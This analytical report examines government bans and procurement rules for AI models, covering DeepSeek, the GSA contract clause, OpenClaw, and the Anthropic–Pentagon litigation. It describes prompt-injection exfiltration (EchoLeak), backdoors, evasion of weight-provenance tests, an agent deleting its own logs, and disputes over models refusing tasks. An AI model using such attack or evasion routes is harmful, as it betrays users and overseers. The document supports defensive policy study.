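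The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would replace this company-by-company approach with a public list of AI from foreign adversaries. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommends FASCSA orders, would keep the list. Agencies could not buy or use anything on it without an exception, such as for research or counterterrorism. A company could get off the list by showing that it was free of an adversary's control. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

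A standing list would save Congress from naming each new Chinese developer, and would treat DeepSeek and its competitors alike. But it would make defining a Chinese model more urgent, because the definition would affect so many products.

### The Homeland Security order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026 under FASCSA, after a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. It applies to civilian agencies but not to their national security systems. Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once and take those companies' products off approved lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove what they already have, including "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

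Agencies must do this "immediately" or ask for an exception, but the order sets no date for finishing or reporting, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether an agency is late. By contrast, the 2017 directive against Kaspersky set deadlines for agencies to report what they had found and to start removing it, and the October order against Acronis has a deadline in January 2027.

An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issue. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of its work, and describe any other safeguards it would use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security, decides. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal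 Register. Agencies had presumably received their copies in July, but a supplier that learned of the order in October would have been too late to ask its government customers to apply.

Until the products are removed, the department encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, add controls against data theft and flag unusual activity. These steps make sense against the app, because a connection to DeepSeek's servers should be easy to spot. They would not reveal that a product hosted by an American company uses DeepSeek's weights, because the traffic would go to that company.

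Most of the department's reasons also concern the app and the service. It cites DeepSeek's servers in China, the Chinese state's access to private companies' infrastructure, and the personal data that DeepSeek collects when someone opens an account. It also cites an analysis by the security company NowSecure, which found that the iPhone app sent some data unencrypted and protected other data with an outdated method. Someone using a DeepSeek model on an American server needs neither a DeepSeek account nor the iPhone app.

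Only one of the reasons that Bot Mutiny quotes applies to weights wherever they run: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." This is possible, but it is true of any downloaded model. The department may have better evidence in the recommendation it reviewed but has not published.

### The arguments for and against

The case for barring officials from DeepSeek's own service is strong, because the company can read whatever they type and Chinese law can compel it to hand that over. American agencies also lose very little by doing so, because the leading American services are more capable.

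A ban is harder to justify for weights that an agency runs on domestic servers, since the model sends nothing to China. Supporters of a ban can reply that any bias or backdoor would still be in the weights, and that tests found DeepSeek's earlier models easy to hijack and prone to writing insecure code. Those are good reasons to test a model before using it and to limit what it can do, but they don't depend on DeepSeek's nationality and may not apply to its newer models.

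Supporters of a complete ban also argue that it is more practical. Under the Czech exception, somebody has to check that each copy cannot contact DeepSeek and that nobody has changed the settings since. A large government with hundreds of offices will sometimes get this wrong. A complete ban is easier to explain and follow, and agencies lose little by it if there are decent substitutes. It works well for DeepSeek's own products but less well for third-party products, because officials first have to find out which ones contain DeepSeek.

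China objected to the motive and did not discuss the technical claims. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, reports that the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching" national security and politicising technology and trade. DeepSeek itself had not replied, despite the headline. China weakens Mao's complaint by restricting American software on similar grounds, but commercial rivalry is part of the background. In September 2026, American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. Beijing has dismissed the accusation, and the Homeland Security order does not cite it.

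The order requires federal agencies to remove DeepSeek and excludes it from federal procurement, but private citizens and businesses may still use it. The order can also affect companies that sell to the government. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) identifies third-party products as a major problem in tracking what the order covers.

### Five hard cases

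"Implementation" has no settled meaning in AI. It could mean a running copy of a DeepSeek model, any product that contains the model's weights, or anything made with DeepSeek's help.

Other American texts define their target more narrowly. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarises a Senate bill that covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer or a company it owns. The bill's wording closely follows the 2022 law that removed TikTok from government phones. The table compares the bill with section 1532 and the Homeland Security order, and its answers are likely readings of the wording, not rulings.

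| Case | Senate bill | Section 1532 | Homeland Security order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's weights on an American company's server | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A version that an American company has trained further | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Another model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Not covered | Probably not covered | Possibly covered |
| A product that switches between DeepSeek and other models | Probably not covered | The DeepSeek part is covered | Probably covered |
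| Program code that a DeepSeek agent wrote | Not covered | Probably not covered | Possibly covered |

DeepSeek's weights were commonly run on American servers from the start. Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1 through their cloud services within days of its release. Their customers used DeepSeek's model but sent their questions to Microsoft or Amazon rather than to DeepSeek. The order covers this arrangement on any natural reading, although most of the department's reasons do not apply to it.

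Further training makes the label less certain. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions censored in China. DeepSeek had done most of the work of producing the weights, but Perplexity's training shaped the model's answers about Tiananmen Square. The phrase "developed using" clearly covers R1 1776. It would also cover a product like Cursor's Composer 2 if Cursor had started from DeepSeek's weights instead of Moonshot's. Covering such models makes sense if the worry is a backdoor, which may survive further training, but not if the worry is political bias that the new developer has removed.

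A model can be trained on DeepSeek's answers, a process called distillation, without containing any of DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek did this itself, using hundreds of thousands of worked answers from its R1 model to train smaller models from Meta and Alibaba. Nvidia also used R1's answers in training its Llama-Nemotron models, which it built from Meta's Llama. On a broad reading of the order, an agency would have to remove Nvidia's models, although Nvidia and Meta are both American companies.

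The broad reading is hard to limit because R1's answers have spread. A public collection called OpenThoughts started with 114,000 examples generated by R1, and anyone can use them for training. Other answers are on ordinary web pages, where AI companies collect text without knowing who or what wrote it. If a single DeepSeek answer in the training data were enough to ban a model, few recent models would be allowed. Officials would need a threshold, such as deliberate use of DeepSeek's answers in training. If the American accusation of distillation is true, the broad reading would also make DeepSeek's own models partly American.

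Some products choose a model for each request, perhaps sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. A company might include DeepSeek among ten models but switch it off for government customers. Removing the product would then add no protection, but an agency that kept it would have to trust the supplier's settings. The agency could require a record of which model answered each request, and check some of the records against the supplier's bills or network traffic.

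Program code is the most difficult case, because developers do "develop" products "using" AI agents. Suppose a contractor's programmer asked a DeepSeek agent to write a sorting function in 2025 and then deleted the agent. The function doesn't contact DeepSeek or contain any weights, and may look exactly like one that a person wrote. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1's programs often had security flaws, which is a reason to examine such code. An agency can review and test the function, as it should any other code, but it could almost never prove which agent wrote it. Applying the order to such code would punish honest contractors who kept records and miss those who hadn't.

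### What suppliers can prove

The simplest check is to ask the supplier. American contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supply or use anything that a FASCSA order covers. The procurement rules define this as a search for information the company already has, and do not require an audit. A contractor's declaration therefore shows only what it knows or is willing to admit. Penalties for false statements give contractors some reason to be honest, but do not help if a contractor's own supplier has misled it.

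The rules also leave contractors unsure what to look for. The National Law Review complained that the earlier order against Acronis left contractors to guess what counts as prohibited "use". A contractor can at least search its computers for a backup program, but for DeepSeek it would have to ask every software supplier which models its products contain and how those models were trained.

A component list is more useful than a general assurance, although it does not show what a supplier has left out. Software companies already use standard formats to list the programs inside a product, and two of these formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and training data. A good list would name each model, its version, where the supplier got it and how the supplier changed it. It could also include a digital fingerprint of the weights, but this identifies only exact copies of a published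 model, because changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint.

Researchers have developed better tests for altered copies by comparing the weights themselves. Developers normally start training a new model from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they give similar answers. Further training usually changes existing weights only slightly. An investigator can treat the weights of the two models as long lists of numbers, *w* and *v*, and calculate their cosine similarity:

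(*w* · *v*) / (|*w*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two random lists of a billion numbers, it is typically about 1/√10⁹, or 0.00003. Real weights are not perfectly random, but a similarity of 0.9 between two large models would be very hard to explain without a common origin.

A dishonest supplier can defeat this simple comparison by rearranging the model's internal units, which reorders its weights without changing its answers. Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford published a test in 2025 that can allow for such rearrangement. The test still requires the weights of both models, which a company that sells only access to its product may refuse to hand over.

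The choice of measurement also matters. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared how widely the weights varied in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, rather than comparing the individual weights. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's work. Huawei denied the claim, and critics argued that unrelated models could show similar patterns. Evidence of this kind would be a weak basis for an agency to remove a product.

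Tests that use only a model's answers are easier to carry out but less certain. In 2025 Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena gave pairs of models the same prompts and compared the next word each one chose. If two models agreed much more often than unrelated models did, the researchers concluded that one was derived from the other. They were right about 90 to 95 percent of the models they identified as derived, and they found 80 to 90 percent of all the derived models in their collection. They tested models far smaller than DeepSeek's, and a supplier trying to hide a model's origin could make the task harder.

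These methods work best when the suspect model contains altered copies of the original weights, and they help much less with detecting distillation. In 2025 the company Copyleaks found that its software attributed about 74 percent of R1's texts to OpenAI's models based on their style. R1 may have learned that style directly from OpenAI's answers, or from web pages where other people had posted them, and a test of style cannot distinguish the two. A model's own account of its origin is no better evidence. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT.

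Buyers can sometimes prove that a product contains DeepSeek but can hardly ever prove that it does not. White-labelled Kaspersky software was easier to trace because it consisted of recognisable program files. Honest suppliers could not comply with an order that required proof that nobody had used DeepSeek at any stage.

### The attempt to define American AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many of the US government's purchasing contracts, ran into the same difficulty when it tried to require American products rather than ban a named supplier. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause published in March, would require contractors to use only "American AI Systems" and prohibit "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

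The draft defined American AI as systems "developed and produced in the United States", a definition so brief that the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* misses it and calls the term undefined. The definition does not settle whether a model counts as American if an American company trains it in Norway or employs researchers in London to develop it. The ban on foreign components went further, and applied to allies as much as to China. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that industry objected to the ban partly because it included open-source data and research. Nearly every AI product depends on work from several countries, so a strict reading of the ban could have excluded nearly all of them.

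The draft did contain a good answer to the problem of products that switch between models. It required a record of the system's routing decisions and the reasons for them. It also required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, all the AI systems they used. Agencies could use these records and disclosures to look for DeepSeek without deciding which products were American.

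GSA softened the clause in June. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), contractors would now have to "maximize the use of" models that met several criteria. An American company subject to American law had to develop and operate the model, and no foreign government could have the power to compel disclosure of US government data. Companies controlled by a foreign adversary could not supply the core model, the data storage or the part that generates answers. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software or published research, were acceptable if they did not create a risk of foreign control.

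This was much closer to a threat model, because it addressed who could obtain the data and who controlled the important parts. But "maximize" is vague, since GSA did not say how much more a contractor should pay, or how much worse a product it should accept, to avoid a foreign model.

Companies continued to object. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed the possible exclusion of open-source AI. ACT (2026), a trade group for app makers, asked GSA to judge foreign components by their risk and to exempt developers of open-weight models that do not host them. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia publishes open models and sells the chips that run them, so it has a commercial interest in what GSA decides. Still, the principle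 addresses the danger of spying well, because a developer that never receives an agency's documents cannot hand them over, but it doesn't address the danger of a backdoor, where authorship matters a great deal.

The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, separates models by how much their developers publish. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a "fully open" model has public design, weights, code and training data. An "open-weight" model comes without its training code and data. Prime contractors do not have to pass the requirements on foreign origin and control down to subcontractors for fully open models, but Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, notes that open-weight models get no such exception. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but not their training data, so they do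 not qualify for the exception.

The distinction makes sense because outsiders can search public training data for poisoned documents or another model's answers. The search may still miss a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

The clause also exempts AI that contractors use only on their internal systems. A contractor that writes code with a DeepSeek agent and delivers only the finished program would normally be exempt. Under the broad reading of the Homeland Security order, however, an agency might have to remove that program. The order became public on the day the clause took effect, and a contractor that read both could still not have known whether its code was acceptable.

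### Substitutes for Chinese weights

An official who used DeepSeek's app can easily switch to an American service. Switching is harder for people who need weights they can run themselves, perhaps to keep their documents on site, because Chinese companies make the most capable models that anyone can download.

OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and the French company Mistral have all published weights that could be used instead. At the end of 2026 the best American open-weight models were a few months behind the best Chinese ones, which were a few months behind the leading closed models. A lag of a few months hardly matters for summarising reports or sorting mail, which models have been able to do well for some time. It matters more for an agent that writes complicated software or looks for security flaws, because each new version has been clearly better at these tasks.

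An agency should compare models on resistance to hijacking as well as general ability, since some American models are easier to hijack than the better Chinese ones. It should test the replacement with its own tools and documents before it deletes the old model.

The substitute may also fail a strict test of origin, as Nvidia's use of R1's answers shows. Buyers can best check a model's origin when it is fully open, like Olmo from the American non-profit Ai2 or Apertus from a group of Swiss public institutions, because they can search its training data. These models tend to be smaller and less capable, so an agency may have to choose between a model whose history it can examine and one that does the job better.

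The weights of Chinese models may become harder to get even where they are legal. Chan reports that in October 2026 Beijing proposed restrictions on exports of certain advanced AI models, which might come to cover published weights.

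## Restrictions based on an agent's access or its maker's control: OpenClaw and Claude

In March 2026, China restricted OpenClaw, an open-source agent program by an Austrian developer, mostly because of what it can access on a computer. The same month, the US Defense Department excluded Claude, an American model, after its maker, Anthropic, refused to let the military use it for every lawful purpose. The bans on DeepSeek, by contrast, all started from the fact that the company is Chinese.

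### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. Users connect it to a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack and tell it to clear their inbox, book a restaurant or check them in for a flight. By March it was a craze in China. Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, then received notices warning them not to install it on office devices.

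The notices ranged from outright bans to a requirement for prior approval. The Star cites one source as saying that the ban extended to the families of military personnel. That goes well beyond an ordinary device ban, because it covers private computers. The precaution makes some sense, since an agent that reads a family's messages may learn where the soldier is, but it would be very hard to enforce.

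Security specialists warned that OpenClaw is dangerous because it has access to private data, can communicate with the outside world, and reads material from strangers. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" because a thief needs all three to steal data. These dangers don't depend on who wrote the program. OpenClaw can also do damage without an attacker. One user reported that it sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage.

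The official guidelines explained how to use OpenClaw more safely rather than telling users to avoid it. The industry ministry's vulnerability platform published six things to do and six to avoid. It told users to install the latest official version, keep the agent off the open internet and give it only the permissions it needed. It also told them to confirm important actions themselves, such as deleting files or sending data, to distrust skills that required them to enter a password or run a script, and to keep detailed logs switched on. A bank that followed this advice would have dealt with much of the danger, though a planted email could still mislead the agent into harmful actions that its permissions allowed.

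Meanwhile, cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to start-ups that built on OpenClaw. National policy encouraged this, as Beijing's 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims to spread agents quickly through the economy. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax all released their own versions, and MiniMax's shares rose nearly 640 percent in the two months after its stock market listing. A government can reasonably subsidize start-ups' use of agents while restricting state banks' use of them, because a start-up that experiments with an agent mostly risks its own files, whereas a state bank risks its customers' records.

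OpenClaw's foreign origin seems to have mattered little. Austria is not a rival of China, anyone can read OpenClaw's code, and official warnings focused mostly on the technology. Beijing could easily have cited Steinberger's move in February to OpenAI, an American company, as a reason for a ban. But China treats data as a matter of national security, and OpenClaw can send text to an American model or through an American messaging app. The Star also mentions a fear of losing control over an important technology, and compares it with the party's earlier campaign against Alibaba, a Chinese company.

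Chinese versions of OpenClaw, such as MiniMax's MaxClaw, offer much the same access. The best test of whether origin mattered would be whether a bank that had to remove OpenClaw could keep MaxClaw. Some employees had to report "related apps", but the sources did not define the term.

### The contract dispute over Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the later dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. From March 2025 the department used a version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets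 without a human decision. While those terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department.

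The Pentagon had a serious argument that in a democracy, the law and elected officials normally decide how the armed forces fight, rather than a company's terms of service. It also worried about delays during an attack. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. But Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the Pentagon could have solved the problem by buying a different model.

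On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second implied that the government needed it.

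Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days.

The formal designations came on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic received notice the next day but did not see one of the formal determinations until 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

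| | Section 3252 of the defence code | FASCSA, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What Claude is kept out of | National security systems | The department's information systems, including those that contractors supply |
| Which court heard the challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

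### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

Michael argued for the section 3252 designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", that the model might degrade as Anthropic added new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. On this account, Claude would be much like Kaspersky's antivirus software, which Kaspersky could change on customers' computers at any time.

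Anthropic replied by describing how the military runs Claude. Once the company delivers a finished model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. A new version is a separate model that someone has to install in place of the old one, after the department and outside cloud companies test it. The two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

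The government offered no evidence against this description, and by the summer it had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. If a customer runs its own copy of an American company's closed model, that model can therefore be as hard for its maker to reach as a downloaded Chinese one. This does not apply to an ordinary office that uses Claude over the internet, because Anthropic or a cloud company hosts the model.

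The government still argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery to impose its own moral views. It could, but so could any other company that sells AI to the Pentagon, and research on backdoors suggests that testing could miss a careful change.

The department's specific reasons for distrusting Anthropic were the company's public criticism and an incident during a military operation, when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use to one of the department's software suppliers. The record does not show whether the executive's concern was technical or moral. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

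One of the government's concessions fits badly with a fear of sabotage. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, although the department could forbid this separately. A saboteur could do far more lasting harm through that software than by making Claude refuse a request, so the concession makes more sense if the Pentagon mainly feared refusals. By contrast, the Homeland Security order on DeepSeek, on a broad reading, covers code that a DeepSeek agent wrote.

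### The California ruling

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, such as planting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act, and Lin found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The best evidence came from the government. Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity.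 The Northern District of California found this hard to reconcile with a real belief that the company was a saboteur.

Hegseth also did not follow the procedure in Section 3252, which requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. In his letters to congressional committees, he said only that none was available. The government conceded that he had no legal authority to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling restricted how the government could exclude Anthropic but left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

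Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, thought the judge had missed the main point. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that uncertainty arises whenever a vital AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This argument is better than the one about backdoors because it does not depend on Anthropic acting secretly. A month later, a higher court accepted a very similar argument.

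### The appeals court divides

The challenge to the FASCSA designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war.

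The final ruling reached the same result but relied much less on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

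This avoids the weakness in Michael's memo. A model that never changes after delivery still behaves as its maker trained it to, and may refuse a task at a bad moment. The evidence that this had happened to the military is weaker, though. The incident the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that its government customers had otherwise only praised the model's performance.

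The judges disagreed most about the definition of a supply chain risk. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously" add unwanted functions, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or control its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, for good or bad reasons. On that reading, the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The statute's wording gives this reading some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the four acts.

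Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's action "spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime. She read the Act as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception, relying on its history as well as its wording. Courts often interpret a general word by the words around it, and here "manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data theft. She also objected that the majority's reading makes manipulation a certainty, not merely a risk, whenever a contractor is willing and able to enforce terms that the department considers too strict.

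Her objection matters especially for AI because every leading model refuses some requests. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude not to help make biological weapons. On the majority's reading, the department could exclude almost any AI company whose refusals it thought unreasonable. The department would still have to make the findings that FASCSA requires, but the court gives officials wide latitude on such questions.

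The two rulings are partly compatible, because only one of the two laws requires an adversary, so the other could apply to Anthropic even if that one does not. They do conflict over the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit held that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the government considered essential.

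On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full appeals court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to it. The prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018.

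The reasoning that the appeals court upheld does not depend on the supplier being foreign. The Pentagon could have made the same argument about a French company that sold the same model with the same restrictions. The Kaspersky ban combined the idea that a supplier can influence how its product works with the idea that a hostile government can direct the supplier. In effect, the majority required only the first. That makes the power easier to use against a domestic company, but it also removes one of the main limits on a ban, since nearly every AI developer influences how its model behaves.

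### When the supplier's own government cuts off access

The Pentagon had worried that Anthropic might withhold its technology from the government, but on 12 June 2026 the government itself ordered the company to restrict access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026).

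Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models kept working. Malay Mail (2026) reports that the order gave no details of the security concern, but that Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, so customers abroad had only Anthropic's description of it.

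If officials had found a serious jailbreak, they had a reason to act quickly. But restricting access by nationality was odd, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Legal convenience may explain the choice better. Export controls let the government restrict what foreigners receive, and officials may have had no equally quick way to suspend a model for everyone.

Rules based on nationality also fit agents badly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls are possible for a chatbot with one user, but an agent that works overnight on requests from an international team has no single user whose nationality could be checked.

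The complete shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic released a newer public version, Fable 5.2, in November. But foreign governments had now seen a service withdrawn, which had previously been only a theoretical risk. An office whose agent relied on Fable 5 lost that model without warning, even if its country was a close American ally. Lists of foreign adversaries do not address this risk, because a friendly government can also create it by putting its own security ahead of foreign customers' convenience, as most governments would.

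Whether the supplier is foreign does matter here, but differently than in the bans on Kaspersky or DeepSeek. Germans cannot vote out the officials who make such a decision, and a German ministry may struggle to challenge an unpublished order in an American court. A ministry that avoids Chinese law by buying from an American company is still exposed to American law. American customers had better legal remedies, but they lost access to the same models on the same day, so having a domestic supplier did not protect them either.

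China may soon have a similar power over its own models. Chan reported that Beijing proposed restrictions on exports of certain advanced AI models in October 2026. China has used export rules this way before. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, China began requiring companies to get a licence to export personalised recommendation technology, which gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

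A licensing rule for AI models would work differently depending on how foreigners use them. When a customer abroad uses a model on a Chinese company's servers, the model never leaves China, but the American order shows that a government can still restrict this access. Published weights are harder to license because posting them online makes them available to everyone at once. Officials would have to allow or block a release for all countries, and could not approve it for Brazil while refusing it for the United States.

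Stopping it would hurt countries that have banned Chinese AI much less than those that rely on it. Downloaded copies would keep working, so foreign users have a good reason to save the current versions before any such rule takes effect.

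## Measures short of a ban, and which routes each one closes

A ministry can make an AI agent safer without banning any product. It can change where the model runs, limit what the agent can reach, require a person to approve some actions, test the model, and make the supplier announce changes. A government can also restrict which data anyone may send to a hostile country. Most of these measures come from ordinary computer security, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security practice.

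The table shows what each measure can do about the five routes if the people responsible carry it out well.

| Measure | Host reads text or alters answers | Agent program or updates misbehave | Backdoor or bias in the weights | Outsider hijacks the agent | Supplier withdraws or degrades service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a domestic server | Closed to the developer | Open | Open | Open | Closed for the current version |
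| Outbound traffic blocked and logged | Open if the host is an approved address | Theft mostly stopped | Theft mostly stopped | Theft mostly stopped | Open |
| Few tools, short-lived credentials | Less to read | Less damage | Less damage | Less damage | Open |
| Human approval | Reading continues, harmful actions reduced | Less damage, if separate software asks for approval | Harmful actions reduced | Harmful actions reduced | Open |
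| Testing | Open | Crude changes found | Bias and crude backdoors found | More resistant model chosen | Large drop in quality found |
| Duty to give notice of changes | Open if the host is dishonest | Open if the maker is dishonest | Open | Open | More time to prepare |
| Legal limits on bulk data | Partly closed for the data covered | Partly closed for the data covered | Open | Open | Open |

### Running the weights on domestic servers

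A developer that does not host its model cannot read what users type or change the model, as with the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

The main cost is hardware. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server that can hold them needs about eight of the most advanced AI chips and costs several hundred thousand dollars. The trade official's agent in the earlier example sends 2.2 million tokens a day. If the server processes 10,000 tokens a second, it could handle one official's daily tokens in 220 seconds and serve about 130 such officials in an eight-hour day. A large ministry can easily justify the expense, but a small agency would probably have to share a server or rent one from a domestic company.

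Whoever runs the server also has to secure it. In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly accessible computers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. A ministry that left its server open in this way would let strangers use its model and any tools connected to it.

### Blocking and logging outbound traffic

A firewall can refuse every connection except those to a short list of approved addresses. This is one of the most useful controls because it works the same way whether a planted email, a backdoor or a bad update made the agent try to send a file. The ministry doesn't need to understand the model or trust its developer.

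An attacker may still get data out through an approved address. In June 2025 Aim Security described EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, leak private data through the address of an image. Microsoft had restricted the sites from which images could load, but the researchers got around this through an approved Microsoft service. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. An agent that depends on a foreign host also could not work unless that host was on the approved list.

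Logs help investigators see what an agent did, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that they can be enormous and repetitive, and may miss what outside tools do. A record of which documents the agent opened for each task would be more useful than a count of the data it sent, since a few extra requests from a hostile host would hardly change the total. The agent should not be able to edit its own logs. In one example from the directorate's guidance, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them because its permissions allow it.

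The firewall itself is cheap, but it blocks web search and many outside tools, and someone has to keep the list of approved addresses up to date.

### Fewer tools, and credentials that expire

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving an agent access only to the resources it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. A calendar agent should see only the meetings of the person who asked for help, and its credentials should expire when the job is done.

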